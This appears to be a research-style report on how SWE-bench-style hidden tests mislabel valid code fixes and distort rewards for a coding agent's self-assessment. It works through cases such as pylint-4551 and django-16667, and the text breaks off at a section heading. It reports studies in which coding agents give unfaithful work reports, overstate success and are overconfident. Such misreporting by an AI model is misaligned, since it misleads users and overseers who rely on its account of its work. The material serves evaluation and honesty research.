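# When hidden tests reject working code: false failure labels and a model's judgement of its own solutions

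## Hidden tests as the label for a model's claim that its code works

Coding agents are programs in which a language model reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands, often with nobody watching each step. Researchers judge the code they write mostly by running tests, which are small programs that call the code and compare its behavior with what the test's author expected. Hidden tests are tests the model never sees. An evaluator runs them on the finished code to decide whether the attempt passes.

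Hidden test results can also be used to check a model's claims about its own code. At the end of a task, a coding agent usually reports that its code works, and a training procedure can reward the model when that report agrees with the tests. But if the tests reject working code, the model's true claim is labelled false. This can happen when a test checks a detail that the task never mentions, such as the exact wording of a warning, or accepts only one of several reasonable readings of the task.

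### From a pull request to a task

The usual format for such tasks goes back to *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which built a benchmark from the history of projects on GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. GitHub users report bugs or request features by opening an issue, a short written report. To resolve it, a contributor submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code, and the project's maintainers merge the request if they accept it. Contributors often add tests to the same pull request to catch the bug if someone reintroduces it.

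Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed test files. Each of these yields a task with four parts:

- the repository, in the state it was in just before the pull request;
- the issue text, including any comments that people posted before the contributor's first commit (later comments might give the solution away);
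- the reference fix, also known as the gold patch, which consists of the pull request's changes to ordinary code;
- the tests, which consist of its changes to test files.

A script separates the last two by looking for words such as "test" in the file paths.

Jimenez and colleagues sorted the tests by running them before and after applying the reference fix. Fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the fix and pass after it, check whether the problem in the issue has been solved. Pass-to-pass tests, which pass both times, catch solutions that break something that used to work. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. They removed tasks that had no fail-to-pass tests, would not install or run, or had tests that crashed on the original code over a missing import or attribute. Such a crash suggests that the tests use a name that only the reference fix introduced. This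 left 2,294 tasks from the 90,000 pull requests.

A task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, shows the format working as intended. A user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The fail-to-pass test calls `kernS` on that input and checks that it returns the expression 2x/(x−1), so any correct repair passes, however it is written. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), for which professional developers screened SWE-bench tasks for quality, gives this as an example of a good task.

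The model receives the repository and the issue text, but not the reference fix or the tests. When it has finished, the evaluation software restores the original code, adds the tests, applies the model's changes and runs the tests. The attempt succeeds only if every test on both lists passes. It gets a 0 if any test fails or is missing from the output, or if the model's changes cannot be applied to the code.

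This procedure doesn't check whether any solution other than the reference fix can pass, because the reference fix is the only one anyone has run against the tests before a task enters the collection. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that the check shows that a pass is possible, but not whether every correct fix would pass. The order of writing also matters, because the issue was written first by someone who did not yet know what the fix would look like, and the tests were written with the fix by someone who did.

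The same format now supplies training data as well as benchmarks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes tasks of this type as a major source of synthetic coding data for foundation models. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model towards whatever gets a higher reward, the reward is the 0 or 1 from the hidden tests.

### Self-assessment and why one would reward it

A self-assessment is a model's statement, or stated probability, that its own solution works, such as "this fixes the crash" in a closing report or a number like 0.85. A user who leaves an agent to work on a task must later decide whether to accept the result or review it line by line, and often has to rely mainly on the agent's report.

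Coding agents' reports on their own work are not very dependable at present. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real sessions and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not fully support. In one case, a user complained of missing database tables, and the agent added code to create them and said they would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every command it was supposed to run. Among 339 claims that agents took back after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated success. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something an agent had done, and found inaccurate self-reporting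 in 22.58% of them. That share grew over time even as the overall rate of such episodes fell. The two studies are not independent, since both draw on SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations, and Yang and colleagues started from Tang and colleagues' annotations.

The errors are also mostly false claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the record of what they had done. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that users have more reason to doubt a claim that code works than an admission that it doesn't.

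Models also appear overconfident when they state probabilities. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that involves changes across several files. They then gave each finished solution to a fresh instance of the same model and asked how likely it was to be correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of its solutions passed the hidden tests. The two figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Any valid solution that the hidden tests rejected adds to the apparent overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a team with good estimates could send solutions with low estimates to human reviewers and accept the rest automatically, but doing so with estimates like these would be dangerous.

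Ordinary training gives a model little reason to admit failure. If the only reward is for passing the tests, a model that fails gets the same reward whether it admits the failure or claims success. One remedy is to reward the report separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early version of this idea, in which a model is trained to disclose when it has taken shortcuts or broken instructions. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI's researchers describe the disclosure as a second output "rewarded solely for honesty", so admitting a fault does not reduce the model's reward for the task. Applying the idea to the claim "my code works" requires a way to find out whether the code works.

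The agent's own tests are a poor guide to whether its code works because, as *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains, the agent writes both the program and the tests from the same interpretation of the specification and keeps going until the two agree. If it has misread the specification, the tests share the mistake. Running the project's existing tests is only a partial check. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) analysed the first passing test run in each of 893 runs of the model Qwen3.6-27B. Even where the agent had run the file or module that contains the hidden tests, 28% of its solutions went on to fail them.

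Hidden tests are appealing for checking a model's claim that its code works because they already exist, they take little compute to run, and the model did not write them. Researchers routinely score a model's self-assessment against a self-assessment label, which is 1 if all the hidden tests pass and 0 otherwise. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) compares models' ratings of their own solutions with the official SWE-bench result, and *Confident and Wrong* (2026) calls that result "the closest thing to ground truth". In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, the hidden tests derive from the same specification that the agent received, whereas in a SWE-bench-style task they come from the pull request and the agent receives the issue.

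### The Brier score

When the self-assessment is a probability, scoring it takes a rule. The most common is the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probability and the label. With q for the probability and a for the label (0 or 1), it is

(q − a)²

and lower is better. Suppose a model says there is an 80% chance that its solution works. If the hidden tests pass, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If they fail, it is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

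The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving its true estimate of the probability. If a model's solutions pass 60% of the time and it gives a probability of 0.6 every time, its average score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If it gives 0.9, the average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse. Giving a probability below 0.6 also worsens the average.

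Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built this rule into training. Their reward is a − (q − a)², where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the stated confidence, and (q − a)² is the Brier score. A correct answer at 0.9 confidence earns 0.99, a wrong answer at 0.9 earns −0.81, and a wrong answer at 0.1 earns only −0.01, so stating low confidence greatly reduces the penalty for a wrong answer. They proved that the reward favours giving the answer most likely to be correct and accurately estimating its chances. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.37 under ordinary correctness rewards and 0.03 under theirs, with almost the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). They tested question answering and mathematics, where a reference answer settles most cases,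 but not repairs to software repositories.

A model can get a low Brier score without being able to tell its good solutions from its bad ones. A forecaster who always states the average pass rate p scores p(1 − p), which can look respectable. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that rescaling CodeLlama's confidence on a set of short Python problems cut its Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248, which was hardly better than repeating the pass rate. In Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex did worse than this baseline. It scored 0.40 when judging finished solutions, whereas always answering 0.35 would have scored about 0.23.

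### Four combinations of solution and test result

The label records whether the hidden tests passed, which can differ from whether the solution works. The report has so far treated the two as the same. A solution is valid if it resolves the task as described and breaks nothing, whether or not it resembles the reference fix. Valid and invalid solutions can each pass or fail the tests, which gives four cases. The table shows a truthful model's Brier score in each case, taking "it works" as a stated probability of 0.9 and "it does not work" as 0.1.

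| | Hidden tests pass (label 1) | Hidden tests fail (label 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid solution | Truthful "it works": 0.01 | **False negative. Truthful "it works": 0.81** |
| Invalid solution | False positive. Truthful "it does not work": 0.81 | Truthful "it does not work": 0.01 |

In the upper left and lower right cells, the label is correct and an accurate claim gets a near-perfect score. In the bold cell, a valid solution fails the hidden tests. The model accurately reports that its solution works, but it receives the same 0.81 as a model that claims its broken code works. Had it wrongly said that its solution did not work, it would have received a near-perfect 0.01. Nobody can detect this problem from the scores afterwards, because a justified 0.9 on a rejected valid solution and an unjustified 0.9 on a broken one produce the same two numbers.

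The lower left cell is the opposite error, in which wrong code passes because the tests are too weak to detect the fault. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that 26.1% of the distinct passing solutions they collected on audited training tasks were wrong. Environments can also break, for example when a repository does not build completely or the grading software needs a network connection it does not have. *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists both among the faults that make the reward independent of what the agent did.

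A wrongly rejected solution is harder to notice than a broken environment, because the tests run normally and the reference fix passes them. Zhang and colleagues found tests that reject correct fixes in more than half of the training tasks whose tests they judged.

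## What makes a solution valid when the task leaves details open

A rejected solution is a false negative only if it was valid. Validity is hard to judge from the task description alone, because a GitHub issue rarely covers everything a programmer has to decide. A user who reports a crash on an unknown file format will seldom specify the wording of the error message or the name of the function that should raise it, so each solution has to choose them. A standard of validity therefore has to separate the choices a model should have got right from the ones it was free to make.

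### Two versions of the standard

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, use a thought experiment to define when tests are overspecified. Competent developers who work in the repository each write a correct fix from the specification, which is everything the agent receives about the task, without seeing the tests or the reference fix. If any reasonable fix would fail the fail-to-pass tests, the tests are overspecified.

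A fix counts as valid only if a competent developer could plausibly write it from the specification and it works for the reported case and closely related inputs. This excludes fixes that are contrived, ignore part of the specification, or repair only the example in the issue.

Aggarwal and Hu turned the question into a scale from 1 to 4 and had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, use it to score tasks. The examples in the table come from the instructions given to the models.

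| Score | Meaning | Problem in the issue | What the tests check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Directly specified | `q.clear()` leaves items in the queue | The queue is empty after `q.clear()` |
| 2 | Reasonably specified: a careful reader would infer the rest | `round_half(2.5)` returns 2.0 instead of 3.0 | The same, and that `round_half(-2.5)` returns -3.0 |
| 3 | Mildly overspecified: one valid choice among several | Exporting to an unknown format should give a clear error | The exact wording of the error message |
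| 4 | Significantly overspecified: how the fix was written | Saving a user whose name contains an emoji crashes | A private function, called directly, replaces the emoji with "?" |

An assertion is a single check inside a test, and a task gets the score of its most overspecified assertion. Every reasonable correct fix passes a task that scores 1 or 2, but at least one fails a task that scores 3 or 4.

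The models had to give a 3 or 4 whenever they could describe a reasonable fix that fails the hidden tests, even if they expected most developers to make the same choice as the test's author. The scale therefore does not measure the rejection rate, the probability that the hidden tests fail a valid solution. In one validation set of 94 tasks, human annotators had found no problem with the tests and at least 90% of the best submissions had passed. Both models still flagged four of these tasks, over details such as the order of a list or the exact text of an error. The tests for those four tasks do reject some valid solutions, but apparently few such solutions are submitted.

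Zhang and colleagues apply their rule to single assertions in SWE-Gym, a collection of about 2,400 training tasks in the SWE-bench format. They count an assertion as faulty if passing it requires information that neither the task statement nor the repository provides. This may be an interface, an exact string, an arbitrary design choice, or behavior that goes beyond the issue. An assertion is not faulty if it relies on details that a developer could infer from the repository, such as a naming convention.

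Their models saw the code that the reference fix edits, similar code elsewhere in the project, and whether each name that the issue does not mention already existed in the repository. Aggarwal and Hu's models saw only the specification and the tests, although they had to answer a question about developers who know the repository. Aggarwal and Hu acknowledge that this can cause both false flags and misses.

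Zhang and colleagues also ran code to support each verdict. For every flagged assertion, a coding agent wrote a "witness", a fix that follows the task statement but handles the disputed detail differently. The task counted as faulty only if the witness failed the tests and the model that wrote it judged it a reasonable reading of the statement. The witnesses were otherwise sound, with 98.3% passing every pass-to-pass test. A witness that fails shows that the tests depend on the disputed detail, but someone still has to judge whether the alternative was reasonable.

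The two versions usually give the same answer, because developers will make different choices about a detail that neither the issue nor the repository settles. They can differ when the repository contains the answer somewhere a competent developer might not look, or when it follows two conventions at once. A test that relies on an obscure but discoverable detail would be acceptable under Zhang and colleagues' rule but might not be under Aggarwal and Hu's question.

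Combining them gives a definition that covers most cases. A solution is valid if it does what the description states, follows what the repository settles and breaks nothing that should still work, however it handles the details left open. The words "should still work" are needed because resolving an issue may require changing existing behavior. Zhang and colleagues found three tasks in which pass-to-pass tests require the old behavior.

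### Stated, settled or left open

Aggarwal and Hu's models listed everything the tests require of a fix, including each name, value, order, type and message. They then marked each requirement as stated in the specification, settled by convention or existing code, or left open. For each open requirement, they had to describe a reasonable fix that violates it or explain why none exists. Only open requirements can make the tests reject a valid solution.

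The type of an exception is usually clear even when the task doesn't state it. Aggarwal and Hu list a standard exception type among the things a careful reader would infer, which puts it at score 2. The exception's message is harder to infer. One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks comes from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. The issue reports that removing a nonexistent permission raises no error, whereas the real service raises `ResourceNotFoundException`. The issue therefore states the type, but the test also requires a particular message that the issue doesn't give. Two witnesses raised the correct exception with a different message, and both failed.

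When a task doesn't specify a name, neighboring files can show which one to use. Suppose a project has classes called `CsvReader` and `JsonReader`, and a user asks for XML support. A test that imports `XmlReader` is fair, because a developer who looked at the existing classes would choose that name. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes a different case, in which a test imports a function that a correct fix need not contain, so many valid solutions fail with import errors.

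Existing code can also support a solution that the tests reject. In a task from Django, a web framework, the username field of the login form had lost its HTML `maxlength` attribute. The test checks that the stored value is the integer 255. Aggarwal and Hu found a rejected fix that stores the text "255", as Django's own character field does, and produces the same HTML as storing the integer would.

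Tasks nearly always leave the exact wording of a warning open. A pandas issue proposed deprecating raw JSON text as input to `read_json` but didn't suggest wording for the warning. The hidden test requires two particular sentences, and both witnesses failed because they worded the warning differently. Zhang and colleagues call such a test a fair regression test but a wrong reward label. Once a project has chosen its wording, its developers may well want a test that protects it, but someone who has only read the issue can't be expected to produce those sentences.

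The hardest cases are fixes that handle only the literal example, because the test may be right to require more than the issue mentions. A version of `round_half` that handles 2.5 but still gets −2.5 wrong has not fixed the bug, so a test of −2.5 is fair. Aggarwal and Hu's instructions treat calls to the same function with different arguments as the same code path, and calls to different functions as different code paths. This distinction helps with another moto task, in which a user asked for long lists of accounts to be split into pages. The test also requires paging for lists of organizational units, a separate operation that the issue never mentions. Both witnesses changed only the first operation and failed, but they were valid under either version of the standard.

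Other cases are harder to decide. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for the research organization Epoch AI, describes an issue about negative hours whose tests also cover negative minutes. Brand and Denain counted the task as erroneous, though they were deliberately strict to estimate an upper bound on errors. Under Aggarwal and Hu's standard, negative minutes look like a closely related input, which would make the test fair.

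Zhang and colleagues' two models disagreed about a task from MONAI, a library for medical imaging. A conversion function was adding a dimension to zero-dimensional arrays. The user who reported this traced it to a NumPy function and demonstrated the cause with the integer 2. The test converts both an array and the integer 5, so a fix that treats only arrays specially will fail. One model judged integers to be outside the issue, while the other judged them part of it because the user had named the root cause and shown it on an integer. The second view seems stronger, since fixing the cause the user identified would have passed the test.

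### Does the merged change define correctness?

The maintainers' decision to merge the reference fix is good evidence that the fix is valid, but it gives little evidence about other solutions, because the maintainers were not reviewing those. This weakens the objection to this approach that maintainers have already decided what is correct by merging the reference fix. Brand and Denain rely partly on that idea when they argue that SWE-bench Verified has few faulty tasks, since maintainers vetted every change in it.

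Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, treat the reference fix as evidence of the intended behavior, though some of its details may be irrelevant to the issue. They cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed from the developers' code, and some made the change in a different place. This shows that a correct fix can differ from the reference in its text, but not whether it may also behave differently.

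Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, give a way to state that question exactly. For any task, let T be the behavior that the tests check, P the behavior that the task requires (explicitly, or implicitly given the repository's documented behavior), and G the behavior of the reference fix. In a well-formed task,

T ⊆ P ⊆ G

The reference fix does everything the description requires (P), but its behavior (G) also includes incidental choices that the description leaves open. Yao and colleagues assume that the tests check only behavior in P, and that P lies within G, because they are looking for wrong solutions that pass. False negatives appear when the tests check behavior in G that lies outside P. If the reference fix defined correctness, P and G would be identical and every incidental choice in the fix would become a requirement.

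Decisions to merge are also less stable than the objection suggests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three projects review 47 human-written fixes that had already been merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix, and they would have merged only about 68%. The setting was somewhat artificial because the issues were old and the usual automated checks were missing. The maintainers also judged about 85% of the fixes to be at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement was about the remaining changes, where taste matters. A maintainer can reject working code because it is verbose or badly styled, and such a rejection does not contradict a model's report that its code works.

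METR found some support for trusting the tests. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. The sample is small, and maintainers who reject working code for poor quality would miss some patches that the tests wrongly failed.

The objection is more persuasive if it is about authority, since maintainers own their project and may insist on one wording or function name. But ordinarily a contributor would learn of the preference during review and change a line. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) points out that issues and pull requests often come out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. The model sees no review comments and gets one attempt. When it says its code works, it is making a claim about the task it received, so a preference that appears only in the hidden tests cannot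 make that claim false.

### Is "reasonable" too vague to use?

The other objection is that people will not agree on which fixes are reasonable. The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu's two models gave the same verdict on 413, or 82.6%. Because both models cleared most tasks, they would agree on about 55% by chance, which makes kappa 0.61. It was 0.62 on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro and 0.82 on 206 validation tasks with clear evidence one way or the other.

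These figures give the objection some support. Between them, the two models flagged 204 of the Verified tasks, but both flagged only 117 of these. So whether a doubtful task counts as faulty depends a good deal on which model judges it.

Vagueness is probably not the only cause, however. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. Three inexpensive models sorted the tasks into flagged and clean, with kappas between 0.55 and 0.77. Kappa was 0.60 for mismatches between instructions and tests and 0.59 for faults in the environment, although deciding whether an environment is broken doesn't require judging what is reasonable. Two stronger coding agents reached 0.80 when naming each task's main defect, if any. Some of the disagreement in such audits must come from raters' mistakes.

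More information may also improve agreement. Zhang and colleagues' models, which saw code from the repository, agreed on which tasks to flag with a kappa of 0.80 across 2,001 tasks. This is only loosely comparable with 0.61, because the tasks differ and kappa depends on how many of them are faulty. In Aggarwal and Hu's experiment, adding the reference fix to the models' instructions raised kappa from 0.78 to 0.87 on 138 tasks.

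Human raters agreed well on the narrower question of whether the statement or the repository determined what an assertion checks, or left it open. Two of Zhang's co-authors judged 75 assertions independently, without seeing the models' verdicts, and their kappa was 0.89. Both called 33 of the 45 assertions flagged by the models open. Of the 30 unflagged ones, one rater called 3 open and the other called 1 open. It is easier to check where the information is than whether a fix is reasonable. These raters had also designed the study together, so outsiders would probably agree less. The 12 flagged assertions that they did not both call open suggest that the models flag too much.

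In its July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI had five engineers review each task that an automated filter had flagged. Their judgments overlapped with the defect categories from OpenAI's agent-assisted review in 74% of cases, but "not broken" was never their most common verdict on a flagged task. Evidently they agreed more easily that a task was faulty than on the kind of fault. A test that requires a name the task doesn't mention can plausibly count as either an overly strict test or an incomplete description. Because every task they reviewed had already been flagged, the 74% does not show how well they would separate faulty tasks from sound ones.

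Raters disagree about correctness even when hidden tests are not involved. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Each patch received five judgments, which were unanimous for 118 patches (62%). In another study they discuss, researchers inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the reference fix and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. A more precise word than "reasonable" would not have resolved those 51, because the task descriptions do not specify the correct behavior.

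The standard is usable, but some cases remain contested, and how they are counted affects every estimate. Brand and Denain estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, with looser criteria giving figures nearer 5%. Aggarwal and Hu count a task as faulty only if both models flag it, so they count 87 disputed tasks as clean. Zhang and colleagues count a task as faulty even if only one model upholds the verdict after review, which accounts for 128 of their 1,091 faulty tasks.

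## Tests that check details the task never mentions

A test is overly specific when it requires one arbitrary choice among several valid ones. The people who write such tests are usually doing their job well. Aggarwal and Hu write that contributors add or edit most of these tests to confirm one fix, not to accept every fix that works. When a contributor writes tests for a bug they have just fixed, the new function already has a name and the code sits in a particular file, so they have no reason to wonder whether somebody else would have chosen another name.

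The benchmark's builders copy the tests without trying any other correct fix on them. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) explains that SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the pull request changed, which are the ones closest to the reference fix. This lets some wrong code through as well, and 7.8% of the passing solutions examined in the paper failed the project's other test files.

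Wang and colleagues generated extra tests to compare passing solutions with the reference fix for the same issue, and 29.6% of the solutions behaved differently from it in some way. Some of those differences are bugs, but where a difference is harmless, a hidden test that required the reference fix's behaviour would have rejected a valid solution.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) divides the faulty tests into "narrow" ones, which enforce implementation details, and "wide" ones, which check functionality missing from the description, as in sympy-18199. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, about half of the faulty tasks had tests for behavior the issue didn't request. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices were each required by tests in about a fifth of the faulty tasks, and some tasks had several of these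 faults.

### A different code path: django-13794

One Django bug shows how a test comes to fit a particular fix, because a maintainer wrote a test before the project had a fix. In Django's web page templates, the `add` filter adds two numbers or joins two pieces of text. A lazy string is text that Django translates only when displaying it. Paroz reported in *add filter is unable to concatenate strings with lazy string* that using the filter to join an ordinary string to a lazy one always gives an empty string, because the addition raises a `TypeError` inside the filter.

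In *Ticket #32208*, Felisiak then attached a test that joins "string" to the lazy string "lazy" and checks that the template produces "stringlazy". Any correct fix passes this test, wherever the new code is placed.

The change that Django merged affects more than the filter. The commit, *Fixed #32208 -- Allowed adding lazy() objects*, which Paroz co-authored, gives lazy objects two new methods, `__add__` and `__radd__`. Python calls these when an object is to the left or right of a plus sign. All lazy objects, including lazy numbers, now support addition, and one of the hidden tests adds two lazy integers. Paroz had not mentioned integers or any use of lazy objects outside the filter.

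A model might instead edit the filter to turn a lazy string into ordinary text before joining. This change would fix the problem Paroz reported and pass the filter tests, but it would fail the integer test, which never calls the filter, so its label would be 0.

A user who signed as real.human had already asked Django's maintainers to give lazy text an `__add__` method, and they closed the request as "wontfix". Anyone who knew this had a good reason to fix the bug inside the filter, although one could argue that the missing `+` was the root cause and that a careful developer would have fixed it there. The error message that Paroz quoted does point to the lazy object. But a developer who added `+` to lazy objects might have supported only text, which would fix the reported bug and could still fail on integers.

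The benchmark's check on the tests cannot detect this. The integer test fails on the original code, because lazy objects did not yet support addition, and passes with the reference fix. A fair test of the reported bug would give the same two results.

### A new function name: pylint-4551

Pylint is a tool that checks Python code for mistakes. It comes with pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the classes in a project. In the issue behind this task, *Use Python type hints for UML generation* on GitHub, a user pointed out that pyreverse ignores type hints, the optional notes in Python code that give the type of a value. The user's example was a class with one input, which should be text but defaults to `None`:

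```python
class C(object):
    def __init__(self, a: str = None):
        self.a = a
```

The user wanted the diagram to show "something like" `a : String`, and said nothing about how the code should do it.

The commit message from the contributor who fixed this describes moving the code that reads the hints into `utils.py` as reusable functions and adding unit tests, which call small pieces of code directly instead of running the whole program. One of the new functions is `get_annotation`. The word "move" suggests that an earlier version of the fix kept this code somewhere else. That version may well have drawn the same diagram, but it would have failed the final tests.

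Suppose a model puts the code that reads the hints in `inspector.py`, another pyreverse file. It runs pyreverse on the user's class, and the type of `a` appears in the diagram. It runs the project's existing tests, and they pass. It correctly reports that the issue is fixed, with a stated probability of 0.9.

The evaluator then adds the hidden tests and starts them. The test runner opens `unittest_pyreverse_writer.py`, which needs three functions from `utils.py`:

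```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The test file imports `get_annotation` from a module that doesn't contain it. Python raises an `ImportError` while loading the file, so none of its tests run and the evaluator records a 0. The model's Brier score is 0.81, although it had checked the behavior the user asked for and described the result accurately.

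A model that had changed nothing would have run into the same `ImportError` and received the same label. The test file separates solutions that define the expected names from those that don't, so it cannot distinguish a working diagram that lacks those names from an untouched program.

Guessing the name `get_annotation`, as OpenAI grants some models might, might not have been enough either, because the same line also imports `infer_node`. That is probably the shared function that the commit message says the contributor created to remove repeated code. A solution would then need both names in the right file.

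SWE-bench's filter for tests that crash on the original code should have excluded this task but didn't. The task also passed the review for SWE-bench Verified, in which three developers checked each task.

New parameters cause the same problem as new functions. In django-14725, the hidden tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description does not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its reasoning showed that it knew of the parameter from Django's release notes. A model that wrote an equally good solution without remembering the parameter would be labelled as having failed, even though it would be right to say that its code worked.

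### An arbitrary return value: django-16667

Return values are harder to judge, because a single assertion can check both the reported bug and an arbitrary detail. Slak's *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError* describes a bug in the part of a Django form where a visitor selects a day, month and year. Slak put the year 1234567821345678 directly into the web address, and the server crashed because Python's date type cannot hold a number that large.

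Slak did not say what the form element should return instead of crashing. The hidden test requires exactly the string "0-0-0".

An obvious repair is to treat the huge year like any other impossible date. The form element already returns the submitted values for those, so the fix only has to do the same for one more kind of error. As Aggarwal and Hu point out, this stops the crash but fails the test. A visitor should see no difference between the two versions. Neither "0-0-0" nor a date in the year 1234567821345678 is a real date, so the example page in Slak's report should show "not ok" for both.

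Slak had a fix from the start and attached a patch to the ticket before any maintainer replied. The description still covers only the crash, which is normal for a bug report. So tests can check details missing from the issue even when one person writes both the report and the fix.

In some tasks, the value the hidden test requires conflicts with the issue. In pylint-4661, the issue proposed moving pylint's data from its own folder in the user's home directory to `~/.local/share/`, in line with a standard for storing such data. The hidden test requires the user's cache directory instead, so a solution that uses the location named in the issue fails. None of the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved the task.

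Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen this test to accept other locations, then reran 30 failed submissions, and all 30 passed. The number that were correct is probably somewhat lower, because the loosened test would also accept a location the issue does not support, such as `/tmp/pylint`.

Hidden tests can also require a specific output for an input that should never occur. In django-12308, a user reported that Django's administration pages displayed data from a JSON field as a Python dictionary instead of valid JSON, and suggested calling an existing method, `prepare_value`. The hidden tests include a dictionary that JSON cannot represent and require its Python form as the output. A solution that follows the user's suggestion raises an error on that dictionary. After Aggarwal and Hu's model removed this case, all 20 of the failed submissions they reran passed.

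These reruns show that the disputed detail was the only error the tests could detect in the failed solutions. Zhang and colleagues instead told the model the missing detail. In the moto task about removing a nonexistent permission, that detail is the wording of the error message. The model Qwen3.5-9B solved the original task in none of eight attempts, but solved it in seven of eight after they added one sentence giving the message. An error message reveals little about how to repair the code, so the model could apparently already fix the bug.

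### A private method and flag: dvc-3490

Python programmers start a name with an underscore to mark it as private, which means outside code should not rely on it. They can rename or delete private code without users noticing.

In dvc-3490, a task from a tool for tracking versions of data and machine learning models, the hidden test relies on a private method and a private flag (a variable that records whether some condition holds). Neither name appears in the issue, so a valid fix with different internal code fails if it lacks the method or flag that the test uses.

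A developer is even less likely to guess these names than `get_annotation`. Public names often follow a pattern that a developer may be able to infer from the repository, but private names are specific to one way of writing the fix. Adding them to the task description isn't a real remedy, because it would tell the model how to write its code. Zhang and colleagues' rules for repairing a description therefore forbid private names. In their audit, if a task's faulty assertion refers to private code, they treat the task as one that a better description cannot fix.

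Tests can also depend on the structure of the reference fix without touching private code. In dvc-4005, from the same project, the issue concerns metrics and plots, but the hidden test calls the method `DvcTree.open` directly. When Zhang and colleagues added this method to the description, Qwen3.5-9B again went from passing on none of eight attempts to passing on seven. This is weaker evidence than the moto result because the method's name also showed the model where the fix belonged, so part of the improvement may come from an easier task.

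### Why a good regression test can be a wrong label

Zhang and colleagues point out, in discussing the pandas warning, that a test can be fair for the project but wrong as a reward label. The same can be true of tests that check function names and return values.

A regression test catches later changes that break working code. Once `get_annotation` exists, other parts of pyreverse may call it, and a test that calls it directly helps the maintainers find the fault quickly if someone breaks it. A test for "0-0-0" is useful too, since other code may come to depend on that value.

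The strictness causes the project little trouble. If a later contributor renames `get_annotation`, the tests fail, but the contributor can read them, see that the name is the only problem and correct the import in the same pull request. A model can't do any of this when the tests are hidden.

The maintainers also run the test on code that already contains the function, but the solver starts from code without it.

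Careful projects can therefore supply bad labels. The pylint contributor moved shared code into reusable functions and tested each one, as many reviewers would ask, and those tests made the task nearly impossible to pass. More tests mean more places where an arbitrary detail can slip in. Among tasks that Qwen3.5-9B solved in some attempts but not all, Zhang and colleagues found that 12.3% of those with a single fail-to-pass test had a test that rejects correct fixes and no successful repair, compared with 31.8% of those with four or more. Larger changes tend to bring more tests and also leave more details open, so the number of tests is probably not the whole explanation.

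## Task descriptions that allow several readings

A task is underspecified when its description and repository leave open something the hidden tests require. This broad definition includes tasks with overly specific tests, such as pylint-4551, where the issue leaves open the function name `get_annotation`. Users of pyreverse don't notice what that function is called. From here on, a task counts as underspecified only when the tests check behavior that matters to users, such as whether a parameter has any effect or whether a function can handle a certain kind of input, but accept only one reasonable reading of the description.

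A task description does not leave a detail open if the repository settles it. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, it gave its investigating agents access to each repository so that they could distinguish ordinary vagueness from requirements that a solver could not reasonably infer.

### A parameter with no effect: scikit-learn-14520

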